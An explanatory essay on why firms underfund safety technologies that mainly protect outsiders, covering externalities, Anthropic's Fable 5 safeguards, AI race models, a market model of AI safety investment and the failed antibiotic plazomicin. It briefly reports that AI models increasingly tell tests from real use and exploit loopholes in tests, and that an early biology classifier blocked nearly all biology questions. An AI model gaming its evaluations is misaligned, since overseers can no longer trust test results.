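# How commercial incentives shape which safety technologies get funded

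## What is a safety technology, and when is it neglected?

A safety technology is one whose main purpose is to make a harm less likely or less severe. Examples include seat belts, vaccines, and software that stops an AI system from helping someone build a weapon. Firms readily develop safety technologies that their customers will pay for, but economic theory gives reasons to expect too little investment in those that mainly protect other people. People disagree about whether AI safety research suffers from this problem, and how badly, partly because they use the same words for different things.

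Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude family of AI models, has built technologies of both sorts. It sells Claude Code, an assistant that writes and edits software, which it opened to the public in May 2025. By February 2026 Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue from all its products then grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. Customers pay for such tools because they get the benefit themselves. In its June 2026 launch announcement for a newer model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that in a test by the payments company Stripe, the model took one day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken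 a whole team more than two months by hand.

Fable 5 also came with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and hand them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests showed that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, so at launch the classifiers blocked almost every question about biology. This protects the possible victims of an attack, but few of them know that the safeguard exists and none are charged for it. Paying customers got worse service, because someone who wanted help reading lab results got the weaker model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, complained that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

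Anthropic also benefited from the safeguard. The alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while researchers built a more precise classifier, and the model would have earned nothing in that time. Another Fable 5 classifier is designed to detect distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic justifies this classifier by the danger of strong models spreading without safeguards, but it also protects the company's investment. Safety technologies vary in how much they benefit people outside the firm and how much they benefit the firm itself.

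### Externalities, public goods and returns

The protection that strangers get from the biology safeguard is an externality, which is a cost or benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller. The danger that the safeguard reduces is also an externality. When a company releases a model that could help a terrorist, the public bears an added danger that isn't reflected in the price or the company's accounts.

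Some safety benefits are public goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and no seller can exclude people who don't pay. A lower chance of a pandemic is one example. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described reducing existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term potential, as a global public good. Public goods are hard to sell because each person can wait for somebody else to pay. Seat belts are much easier to sell because a seat belt mainly protects its wearer, who has often paid for it.

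A laboratory's research also benefits its competitors. A laboratory that publishes a better way to test AI models helps every other laboratory that tests models. The value that others, including rivals, get from research without paying for it is called a spillover.

Suppose a research project costs $30 million and produces results worth $100 million to society as a whole, including $20 million that the firm doing the research can collect. The social return is $100 million and the private return is $20 million, so appropriability, the share of an invention's value that the inventor can keep, is one fifth. If the project goes ahead, society gains a net $70 million but the firm loses $10 million, so the firm has good reason to turn it down.

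That calculation applies to innovation in general, not just to safety. CORE Econ's economics textbook says that innovating firms may invest too little because they cannot capture all the benefits they generate. Patents and other intellectual property rights only partly solve this, because weak rights reward the inventor too little and strong ones stop new inventions from spreading. The developer of a coding assistant also captures only part of its value, since rivals copy its features and the people who use the resulting software share in the savings. So anyone who argues that safety research in particular is underfunded needs the further premise that firms capture a smaller share of its value than they do with other research.

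### Defensive, safety and substitute technologies

If markets undersupply protection, governments and donors might try to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper. He argued that probably nobody can stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans get broken, which may be tolerable for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could end humanity. People can still influence how fast each technology develops and perhaps the sequence. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies down and speeding beneficial ones up, especially those "that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, that means getting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors before biological weapons spread.

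The first step of this argument is open to doubt. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) points out that house locks are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. He also thinks it plausible that public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so costly to develop that nobody built them. If he is right, a society can change a technology's commercial potential, because that potential depends partly on what the public will tolerate.

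Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into advice for people who govern research. Their model is climate policy, where advancing low-emission technologies early reduces a harm that other technologies cause. The 2022 version proposed a "responsible innovation principle". The 2023 revision more modestly presents the approach as one perspective among several, to use alongside broader governance.

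Anders Sandberg and his co-authors divide risk-reducing technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg gives examples of each in a later chapter that draws on their joint paper (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*).

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture, for example, reduces the emissions of a power plant that still burns fossil fuel.
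- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is. Sandberg's example is the seat belt, which does not change how a car works.
- Substitute technologies do the same job with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuel.

"Safety technology" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, where it covers the whole list. The boundary is not sharp, since a seat belt is part of the car. A vaccine is a clearer case of defence because it does not change the virus. It is also a countermeasure, a safety technology that protects against a hazard created by something else.

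Fable 5 has some of each. Its classifiers are defensive because they sit outside the model and leave it unchanged. The weaker model that answers in its place is a substitute. Training Fable 5 itself to decline dangerous requests would be a safety technology in the narrow sense.

None of these types inherently lacks customers. Funding depends on how much of the benefit reaches the person who pays. A household that buys solar panels gets electricity, so it has a reason to pay even if it doesn't care about the climate. Installing carbon capture raises a coal plant's costs, so the owner has no financial reason to do it unless a law or subsidy provides one.

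It can also be hard to tell whether a technology reduces risk at all. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts argued that a country behind such a shield would be more likely to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective on balance. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now class it that way. He accepts that some cases are easy, such as flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering, but most of those involve technology that already exists. A funder who wants to support protective research on future technology has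 to forecast whether it will reduce risk, and may be wrong.

### Kinds of AI safety work

AI safety research includes several kinds of work, which benefit different people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answers they rate highly. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to try to determine what it is computing. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Before releasing Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic ran an automated check of the underlying model for deception and cooperation with misuse. Robustness research aims to build systems that withstand what the survey *AI safety* (2020) calls perturbations, such as strange or hostile inputs. Misuse safeguards, such as the biology classifier, stop people from using a model to do harm.

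The same work can serve both safety and capability. Capability here means what an AI system can do for its user, or research meant to increase it. The same survey includes this overlap in its definition of technical AI safety, which is work on achieving "safety and utility". For example, RLHF can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and it also teaches the model to give answers that customers like.

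In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules that the biology classifier learns from and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer requests to the weaker model. The staff were working on a safety technology, but customers noticed a better product. Axios counted the looser safeguards among Anthropic's efforts to retain customers. An accountant could reasonably record the staff's hours under either safety or capability, and any total for spending on AI safety depends on many such choices.

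### Why a useful technology may be missing

Some technologies are missing because they are not feasible. Sandberg recalls that Emanuel Swedenborg saw in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight, which no investor of the time could have bought. Other technologies are missing because hardly anyone wants them, which Sandberg thinks is why bans on human reproductive cloning have held. Still others are feasible and people want them, but nobody pays engineers to build them. Sandberg writes of "sleeping beauties", known technologies that go undeveloped for a long time until they get the right investment or effort, and gives long-range semaphore signalling as an example.

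A technology is evidence of a failure of incentives only if people want it, engineers could build it and nobody will pay for it. Such a technology can be hard to recognise, because sales figures look the same for a product that nobody wants and for a protection that a billion people each want a little but cannot buy. The proper test is to add up what the protection is worth to everyone who would benefit, including those who will never deal with the seller, and compare the total with the cost.

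Feasibility is also hard to judge, because it depends partly on past spending. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete. Its price has fallen by about 20% for every doubling of the total number of panels shipped, and Sandberg credits persistent interest in improving the technology despite the high early costs. Early on, it would have been fair to call solar panels both impractical and underfunded. The same uncertainty applies to AI safety. If no one has a reliable method for checking the aims of a very capable AI system, we can't tell from that alone whether the problem is too hard for now or too few people have worked on it.

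### What "underfunded" can mean

People who call AI safety underfunded may mean any of three claims:

- Spending on safety is small beside spending on capability.
- Spending on safety is below the level that would be best for society, which is the level at which one more dollar of research would bring just one more dollar of benefit to everyone together.
- Spending on safety is further below its best level than spending on other research is.

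Bostrom's paper uses the first two senses of neglect, applied to existential risk as a whole. He compares amounts of research when he complains that there is more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks. He also wants institutions that would supply risk reduction in "something approaching optimal amounts", which requires some idea of the optimal amount. The comparison with other research matters because, if firms invest too little in nearly all research, safety research can fall short of its optimal level without being unusual.

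These claims can come apart. The figures in this table are invented, and capability stands in for other research.

| Capability: actual spending | Capability: best level | Safety: actual spending | Safety: best level | Result for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | Small beside capability, but at its best level |
| 100 | 300 | 1 | 2 | Small and too low, but closer to its best level than capability is |
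| 100 | 120 | 1 | 10 | Underfunded in every sense |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 200 | As large as capability, and still far too low |

In the last row, firms spend more on capability than is best for society. This can happen if new capabilities harm outsiders and the firms do not have to pay for that harm.

A small budget may still be a sign that more funding would be especially useful. Sandberg notes that the earliest investigations of a new area often yield a great deal of knowledge, while later ones take more effort and yield less. Where this pattern holds, an extra dollar buys more in a small young field than in a large old one. But Sandberg also describes technologies that need heavy investment before they show much progress.

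The claims need different evidence. Budgets and headcounts are enough to show that safety spending is small compared with capability spending, provided people agree on what counts as safety. Showing that safety spending is below its best level requires estimating how much harm further research would prevent and what preventing it is worth. Comparing safety research with other research requires such an estimate for each.

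## Why do firms fund capabilities and pass over countermeasures?

A profit-seeking firm funds a project when the part of the benefit it can keep exceeds the cost. Capabilities often meet this condition because customers pay for them. A countermeasure can be worth more to society and still fail to meet it, because the firm's share of the benefit is so small.

Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a capability, such as a better coding assistant, and expects it to bring in $40 million. It could instead spend the $10 million on a countermeasure, such as a system that detects fraudsters who use AI, and prevent $200 million of harm. Strangers would have borne nearly all of that harm. The firm's share would have been 3%, or $6 million, in compensation and lost sales. This is less than the countermeasure costs, so the firm turns it down. The countermeasure would be profitable only if the firm's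 share were above 5%.

Even a share of 10% might not be enough. If the firm has only one team of engineers who could do either job, the countermeasure has to be worth more to the firm than the capability's $40 million, which requires a share above 20%. A firm that could easily hire a second team would do both projects at any share above 5%. The higher threshold therefore matters when a laboratory is short of something it can't quickly buy, such as computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that serving customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips.

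Society would rank the two projects in the opposite order. According to the textbook chapter *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation*, economists have found that an inventor receives between a third and a half of an innovation's total benefits. At that rate, a capability that earns the firm $40 million is worth $80 million to $120 million to society as a whole, including the firm. After costs, society gains at most $110 million from the capability, compared with $190 million from the countermeasure.

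A firm may fund a project even if it captures only a small share of the benefit. Knowledge Problem's *Should the Government Fund Scientific Research?*, a blog post on economics, disputes the common claim that markets cannot supply public goods properly. It argues that a party that gains enough from a good to cover its cost will supply it, even if others benefit for free. That is correct, and if the countermeasure had prevented $2 billion of harm, a 3% share would have been worth $60 million, and the firm would have chosen it over the capability. But the firm would still stop spending too early. With a 3% share, it gains from spending another dollar only if that dollar prevents more than about $33 of harm, whereas society gains if the dollar prevents more than $1.

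### Why firms underinvest in research of all kinds

Economists developed this argument around 1960, for research in general. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) dealt with research whose uses nobody can foresee. The results of such research often prove useful outside the industry that paid for it, so a company with a narrow range of products can exploit few of them. Nelson expected the companies that funded it to be those with a wide range of products. His literature survey from the same year, *The Economics of Invention*, stressed how strongly perceived profit opportunities motivate inventors.

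Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that markets underinvest in invention because it is risky, because knowledge is hard to own, and because using knowledge does not use it up. Inventors can't insure against failure, because insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, though only imperfectly. Knowledge is hard to own because anyone who buys it can reproduce it at almost no cost, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. It is also hard to sell, because buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Once a discovery exists, society does best if everybody can use it for free, but then the discoverer earns nothing.

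Arrow illustrated the ownership problem with the discovery that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the discovery's full value, its owner would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, later inventors who test related metals because of the discovery, and the people who benefit from what those inventors find. No patent law could enforce all these charges. Arrow therefore expected firms to neglect basic research most, since its main use is in further research.

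He also compared monopoly with competition. Suppose a monopolist earns $30 million a year and a cheaper process would raise that to $50 million. The process is worth $20 million a year to the monopolist. An independent inventor who licenses the same process to a competitive industry could earn up to the full $50 million, because the inventor has no existing profits to lose. By the same reasoning, a company with a profitable risky product has less to gain from a safer substitute than a newcomer does. Nelson saw a possible advantage in monopoly, because a firm that feels secure in its market might be better placed to hold on to a discovery until it finds a use for it.

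Decades later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written but thought that both early papers had treated uncertainty too neatly. Inventors often fail to imagine the path their research will take, so they can't assign it a probability. This weakens the investment rule, which needs a figure for B, because nobody has a reliable figure for a countermeasure against something that has never happened. Nelson also came to think it misleading to explain universities and public laboratories only as remedies for market failure, since they have their own traditions and ways of working.

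### Evidence that research follows the market

Much of the best evidence on how firms choose research projects comes from the drug industry. A good drug creates its own sales, so showing that companies develop more drugs where sales are high would prove little. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boomers. They worked out how much people of each age use each category of drug, held those patterns fixed, and calculated how changes in population and income would change the size of each market. They then compared these calculated changes with the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved.

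As the baby boomers aged, fewer new drugs appeared in categories used by young people and more in those used by middle-aged people. A 1% increase in the size of the potential market led to roughly 6% more new drugs, many of them generic copies of existing ones. The increase was about 4% for nongeneric drugs and 4% to 6% for drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market.

A response of that size looks implausible, but part of it comes from how Acemoglu and Linn measured the market. In another set of data, a 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in the actual market, so the number of innovative drugs was growing roughly in proportion to actual sales. The additional drugs may also have been less useful than the average one. The two economists also conclude that companies' research responded to changes in the market 10 to 20 years before they came.

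Their theory also explains why some diseases attract no research at all. Let d be the number of new drugs that each dollar of research yields on average, π the yearly profit from owning the best drug of its type, and r the interest rate. Innovations then arrive at the rate

n = max(dπ − r, 0).

If a new drug costs $1 billion to research on average and the interest rate is 5%, nobody does any research until the prospective profit passes $50 million a year. Profit depends on how many patients there are and what they can pay. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that this is why companies do too little research on malaria.

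Other economists have found a much weaker response. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues) estimates that a 10% larger market brings only about 2.5% more new chemical entities. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins) examines an earlier stage, biomedical research, and finds that market size had no causal effect on it in the decade after the United States began to subsidise prescription drugs for older people through Medicare Part D. A larger market may therefore bring more finished products without more of the science behind them. If the same holds for AI, customers' demand for safe products would fund safeguards more readily than basic research into how models work.

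A change in prices can also redirect research. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of air conditioners sold at Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Over the next decade, its cost changed little and its efficiency improved a great deal. The study attributed this to higher energy prices, which made inefficient models more expensive for customers to run.

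### Why the share is smaller for safety

The main reason to expect a firm to capture less of the value of a countermeasure than of a capability is that a capability's benefits go first to the paying customer, while a countermeasure often protects strangers. Customers can stop buying from an AI company whose product harms them, but a company that harms strangers loses nothing unless a court, a regulator or public anger makes it pay.

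Victims may also be unable to tell who harmed them. Someone who loses money to a well-written fraudulent email rarely learns whether an AI wrote it, let alone which company's AI. If victims can trace 30% of the harm to a company and recover 10% of what they trace, the company pays for 3% of the harm it contributed to. These assumptions are not unusual, and they give the same share as the example above.

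The share of the risk that a company bears shrinks further when the possible harm is very large, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the owners can lose only their $10 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million. They bear 1% of the risk even if a court would hold the company liable for every dollar. If the possible damage were ten trillion dollars, they would bear 0.1%. Once the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth, the company's incentive to prevent it stops growing.

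Buyers who care about safety still need to be able to tell which AI models are safe. Arrow suggested that people who can't judge a particular piece of information may pay what such information has been worth on average. Buyers of AI models who reason this way will pay a careful developer no more than a careless one. The careful developer also can't easily prove that its model is safer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

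When rivals copy a firm's research, the firm captures less of the benefit, whether the research is on capabilities or safety. A firm can keep a capability secret and sell access to the model that has it. Keeping a safety method secret would also raise the firm's share of the benefit, but society would lose much of that benefit because rivals' models would stay as dangerous as before.

### Racing

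As discussed above, firms may neglect safety when others bear the harm. In a race, developers may neglect it even though a disaster would hurt them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

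A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity": at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the simplest case, in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of n teams trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

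s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. Precautions weaken as the number of teams or their enmity grows. They strengthen as μ grows, because skill then matters more and cutting corners wins less.

The paper has further formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
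|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about rivals increases the danger because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but Armstrong and colleagues found that when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make a weak and reckless one less likely to win.

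These results rest on strong assumptions: there is a single prize, every precaution slows a team down, and no customer prefers the safer product. The 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* relaxes the last one. In its model, developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but a developer that ignores safety may be found out, and its product then earns nothing. For example, a careless developer that moves twice as fast as its one careful rival gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and any bonus for finishing first, carelessness is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is below one in four. A public that is good at catching careless developers can therefore reverse the incentive to cut corners.

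There is some evidence that people behave as the race models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move and their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Risk attitudes alone did not explain the pattern. The game was simplified, however, and a company's board also has to consider lawyers, customers and the company's reputation.

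Gan separates the race for a prize from the externality, which is the danger each laboratory imposes on the others. In his model, three laboratories divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and a catastrophe would destroy what all of them stand to gain. A laboratory that speeds up improves its odds of winning but counts only the added danger to itself. In the main scenario, the laboratories rush through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

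Removing the contest but not the externality closes more than 90% of that gap in risk. The contest's share depends on which of the two is removed first, and averages 65% across both orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. On these numbers, making each laboratory answer for all the danger it adds would still leave a large part of the problem.

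In the model, larger safety budgets alone also leave a high risk of catastrophe. Laboratories start by giving 5% of their computing power to safety. Forcing all of them to give 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because they are still racing and safety knowledge takes time to build up. Gan likewise expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

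These figures follow from a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to put half their computing power into capability research. We can't learn from the model whether real companies are racing that hard.

### A market in which customers want safety

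Race models leave out ordinary customers, who are the main reason to think that the market might reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) focuses on them. It considers one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. When the chatbot causes an accident, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or is fined, while the provider is not directly harmed.

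Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safe, for example by collecting more data for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and market prices follow from that.

All parties look ahead, so the provider considers the later bargaining when it decides how much to invest. Safety training has diminishing returns. A firm's cost per unit sold is a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety training, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. The firm's own data counts in full towards N. The provider's data counts for less because it is less relevant to the firm's business, but it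 helps every firm.

Each firm has a target level of safety and tops up what the provider supplies to reach it. If the provider does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls. If the provider does enough by itself, the firms add nothing.

Competition pushes the firms' target above the level they would choose together to maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and gains partly by taking business from the others. When enough firms sell similar enough products, the target even exceeds the level that is best for firms and consumers combined. With fewer firms, or with products that differ more, it can fall below that level.

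More competition does not always mean more safety. Competition also lowers profits, and a firm that sells less gains less from making each sale safer. Each firm's safety target falls as more firms enter the market, but it first falls and then rises as their products become more alike.

The provider is in a weaker position because it gets only part of the extra value that a safer model brings the firms. It can charge more for a safer model, but how much more depends on its bargaining power. Suppose the firms pay by subscription and the provider gets half of the gain from each deal. It will stop investing when one more dollar of safety work brings the firms two dollars, whereas a provider that received the whole gain would continue until the return fell to one dollar. This is the earlier investment rule with s at one half. The firms would be better off paying the provider to do more, but by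 the time they bargain, the provider has already spent the money and the negotiation doesn't oblige them to cover it.

Competition among the firms partly offsets this, because each will pay extra for safety that gives it an advantage over the others. Whether the provider underinvests therefore depends on the market, but it always underinvests when the firms are still adding safety training of their own.

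Tsoy then considers rules that set a minimum level of safety. A minimum for the firms' finished products changes nothing if it is below their target. If it is above, the firms meet it, and the provider invests at least as much as before. If the minimum applies to the provider's model instead, the provider meets it and the firms may cut their own safety work, but total safety does not fall. Firms may stop using AI if the standard for their products is too strict, and the provider will leave the market if the standard for its model makes it unprofitable.

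An earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari showed that weak safety rules could backfire and reduce investment. Tsoy says his result differs because the earlier model treats costs more simply and does not model competition and bargaining directly. His conclusion depends on perfect enforcement, which no regulator achieves.

In the model, fines for accidents and subsidies for safety training also raise investment, but fines reduce the companies' profits and subsidies use public funds. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, since the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety work, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages that work. The first effect is stronger if safety training can prevent most of the accidents.

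The model is limited to everyday errors, such as toxic language and bad advice, which become rarer in a predictable way with more training. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers. An appendix adds that harm and shows that the best level of safety could then be higher or lower, because safer products also sell more and so lead to more accidents. Neither version includes harm to third parties, such as the victims of a biological attack.

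### When firms do pay for protection

Defenders of the market can point out that much of what people call safety is also reliability. A bank will not hand its customer service to a model that invents account balances, and a developer who fixes the problem will win the bank's business. This incentive does not depend on altruism. The buyer suffers from the failure, notices it quickly and can switch to another supplier, so the seller keeps a large share of the value of preventing it. RLHF is the obvious example in AI, and Tsoy's result that rivals try to outdo each other on safety applies to cases like this.

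The risk of scandal can give a firm reason to protect people who aren't its customers. If a newspaper can connect a harm to a company, buyers may leave even though the victims were strangers. In the opening example, the countermeasure was worth $6 million to the firm and cost $10 million. If it would also prevent a scandal that has a 5% chance of happening and would cost the firm $100 million, it is worth another $5 million, and the firm funds it. Staff can have the same effect. If a company's best engineers would leave or demand higher pay because they thought it reckless, avoiding an extra $5 million in wages would also be enough to change the decision.

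This does not require unusually patient managers either. *R and D is a huge externality so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that owners who plan to retire soon still care about a company's distant future, because the price they sell it for depends on its prospects. A reputation for safety is part of those prospects.

Companies do spend money on protecting outsiders. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In the same year, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Because most such measures were voluntary, they suggest that AI companies gain something from protecting strangers, although they do not show that the companies did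 enough.

All of these pressures depend on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it to the company. They work best when failures are frequent and small, because buyers can then learn which products are safe and companies can learn how much a failure hurts them. They work badly for a danger that has never materialised, because there has been no scandal to learn from and customers cannot compare suppliers' records. Pressure from staff may be the exception, since people who work on a model can worry about it before anything has gone wrong, but their influence depends on how easily the company could replace them.

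Reputation also gives a company less reason to be careful when the possible loss exceeds the company's value, because a firm that has already lost everything has no reputation left to protect. A company that expects to win a decisive lead within a year or two may decide that the lead is worth damaging its reputation. Competition can therefore make AI companies more careful about wrong answers while making them less careful about catastrophe.

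Harms that strangers suffer but can see, such as fraud, stolen data and fake sexual images, fall between these two cases. The company's share of these harms rises when victims can trace them to a particular model and when courts or customers respond, so the same countermeasure can be a good investment in one country but not in another.

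## What happened in other industries when a countermeasure had no paying customer?

For a long time, people knew roughly how to make reserve antibiotics, vaccines for rare diseases, power-station scrubbers and car airbags, but few customers would pay for them. In each industry somebody, usually a government, eventually let firms keep a larger share of the benefit, and the way they did this affected what engineers and scientists went on to invent.

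### Antibiotics

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so doctors try to save a new one for infections that nothing else will cure. Most of the people who benefit never take it. They are safer because the drug exists and because sparing use means it will probably still work if they need it in ten years. But hospitals pay by the dose, and NHS England accepts in its guidance to suppliers that keeping a drug out of circulation until patients need it is not commercially viable.

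Achaogen, a small American company, spent 15 years on the antibiotic plazomicin. *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin* (Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth, 2024) reconstructs what happened from the company's accounts. Achaogen raised its first $15.7 million in 2004 and began human trials in 2009. The drug's main target was a group of gut bacteria known as CRE, which resist some of the strongest antibiotics in use. Achaogen raised $770 million in all, 71% of it from investors, 26% from government grants and 3% from charities. The government money came mostly from American agencies that wanted new antibiotics for biodefence.

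In June 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Achaogen's antibiotic plazomicin for complicated urinary tract infections in patients with few or no alternatives. It refused a wider approval for infections with carbapenem-resistant Enterobacteriaceae (CRE) because Achaogen had enrolled too few patients in its CRE trial. A stock analyst had once forecast American revenue of $63 million. Sales in 2018 were $0.8 million, or roughly 160 courses at the launch price of about $4,955 each. That year the company spent $103 million on research and $71 million on administration, including a sales force, and Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019) reports a net loss of $186 million. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. The Indian company Cipla bought the rights to plazomicin outside China for $4.65 million upfront.

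Hospitals had a financial reason to avoid plazomicin. American insurers often pay a hospital a lump sum per patient, and plazomicin cost $945 a day, compared with $56 for colistin, an old antibiotic. Some observers think the market valued plazomicin correctly. It can damage the kidneys and hearing, doctors have to monitor its level in the blood, and the main trial showed only that it was no worse than standard treatment. But in the small CRE trial, patients given plazomicin had fewer deaths or serious complications than those given a colistin-based treatment.

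CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* (2019) reports that in the year to January 2019, one rival to Achaogen's drug for CRE sold an estimated $92.7 million and another $7.9 million, so hospitals would buy a new antibiotic if they found it useful enough. But experts cited by Wells and colleagues estimated that a company needs $350 million over ten years just to keep a new antibiotic on the market, without repaying its investors. To also recover a sum like Achaogen's $770 million in that time, it would need $112 million a year, more than even the better-selling rival sold.

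Companies with other antibiotics also did badly, so Achaogen's choice of drug does not explain its failure. Tetraphase, another American company, won approval for an antibiotic in the same year as Achaogen. According to the review *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria*, investors once valued Tetraphase at $1.8 billion, but it was almost worthless when its owners sold it in 2020. Wells and colleagues say that every small company that got an antibacterial drug approved in the United States after 2010 either went bankrupt or left its investors with a loss.

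The UK has tried paying for an antibiotic's availability instead of its use. According to *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*, by NICE, the body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost, the health service awarded contracts for two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, in July 2022. The companies receive a fixed annual fee however many doses doctors prescribe, so they gain nothing by encouraging overuse. To inform the fee, Woods, Kearns, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of new antimicrobials*, estimated how much health each drug would add across the whole population, after allowing for what the same money could do elsewhere. This is close to the right way to value a countermeasure, because it includes benefits to people who may never take the drug.

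The fee was £10 million a year, and National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement* reported plans to allow up to £20 million for drugs of particularly good value. Even £10 million a year would total £100 million over ten years, more than a third of what the experts thought a company needed to keep its drug on sale. The company would still need several other countries to pay in the same way.

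Progress since then has been slow. Contracts under the expanded scheme start at three years and can run for up to 15, according to AMR.Solutions (2024), a newsletter on antibiotic policy. The NHS England tender set a start date of 1 April 2026, but in June 2026 the health minister Sharon Hodgson (2026) told Parliament in the written answer *Antimicrobials: Contracts* that awards were likely in November, with contracts beginning in early 2027. A large drug company can wait out a delay like that, but by the end Achaogen had money for only about one more quarter.

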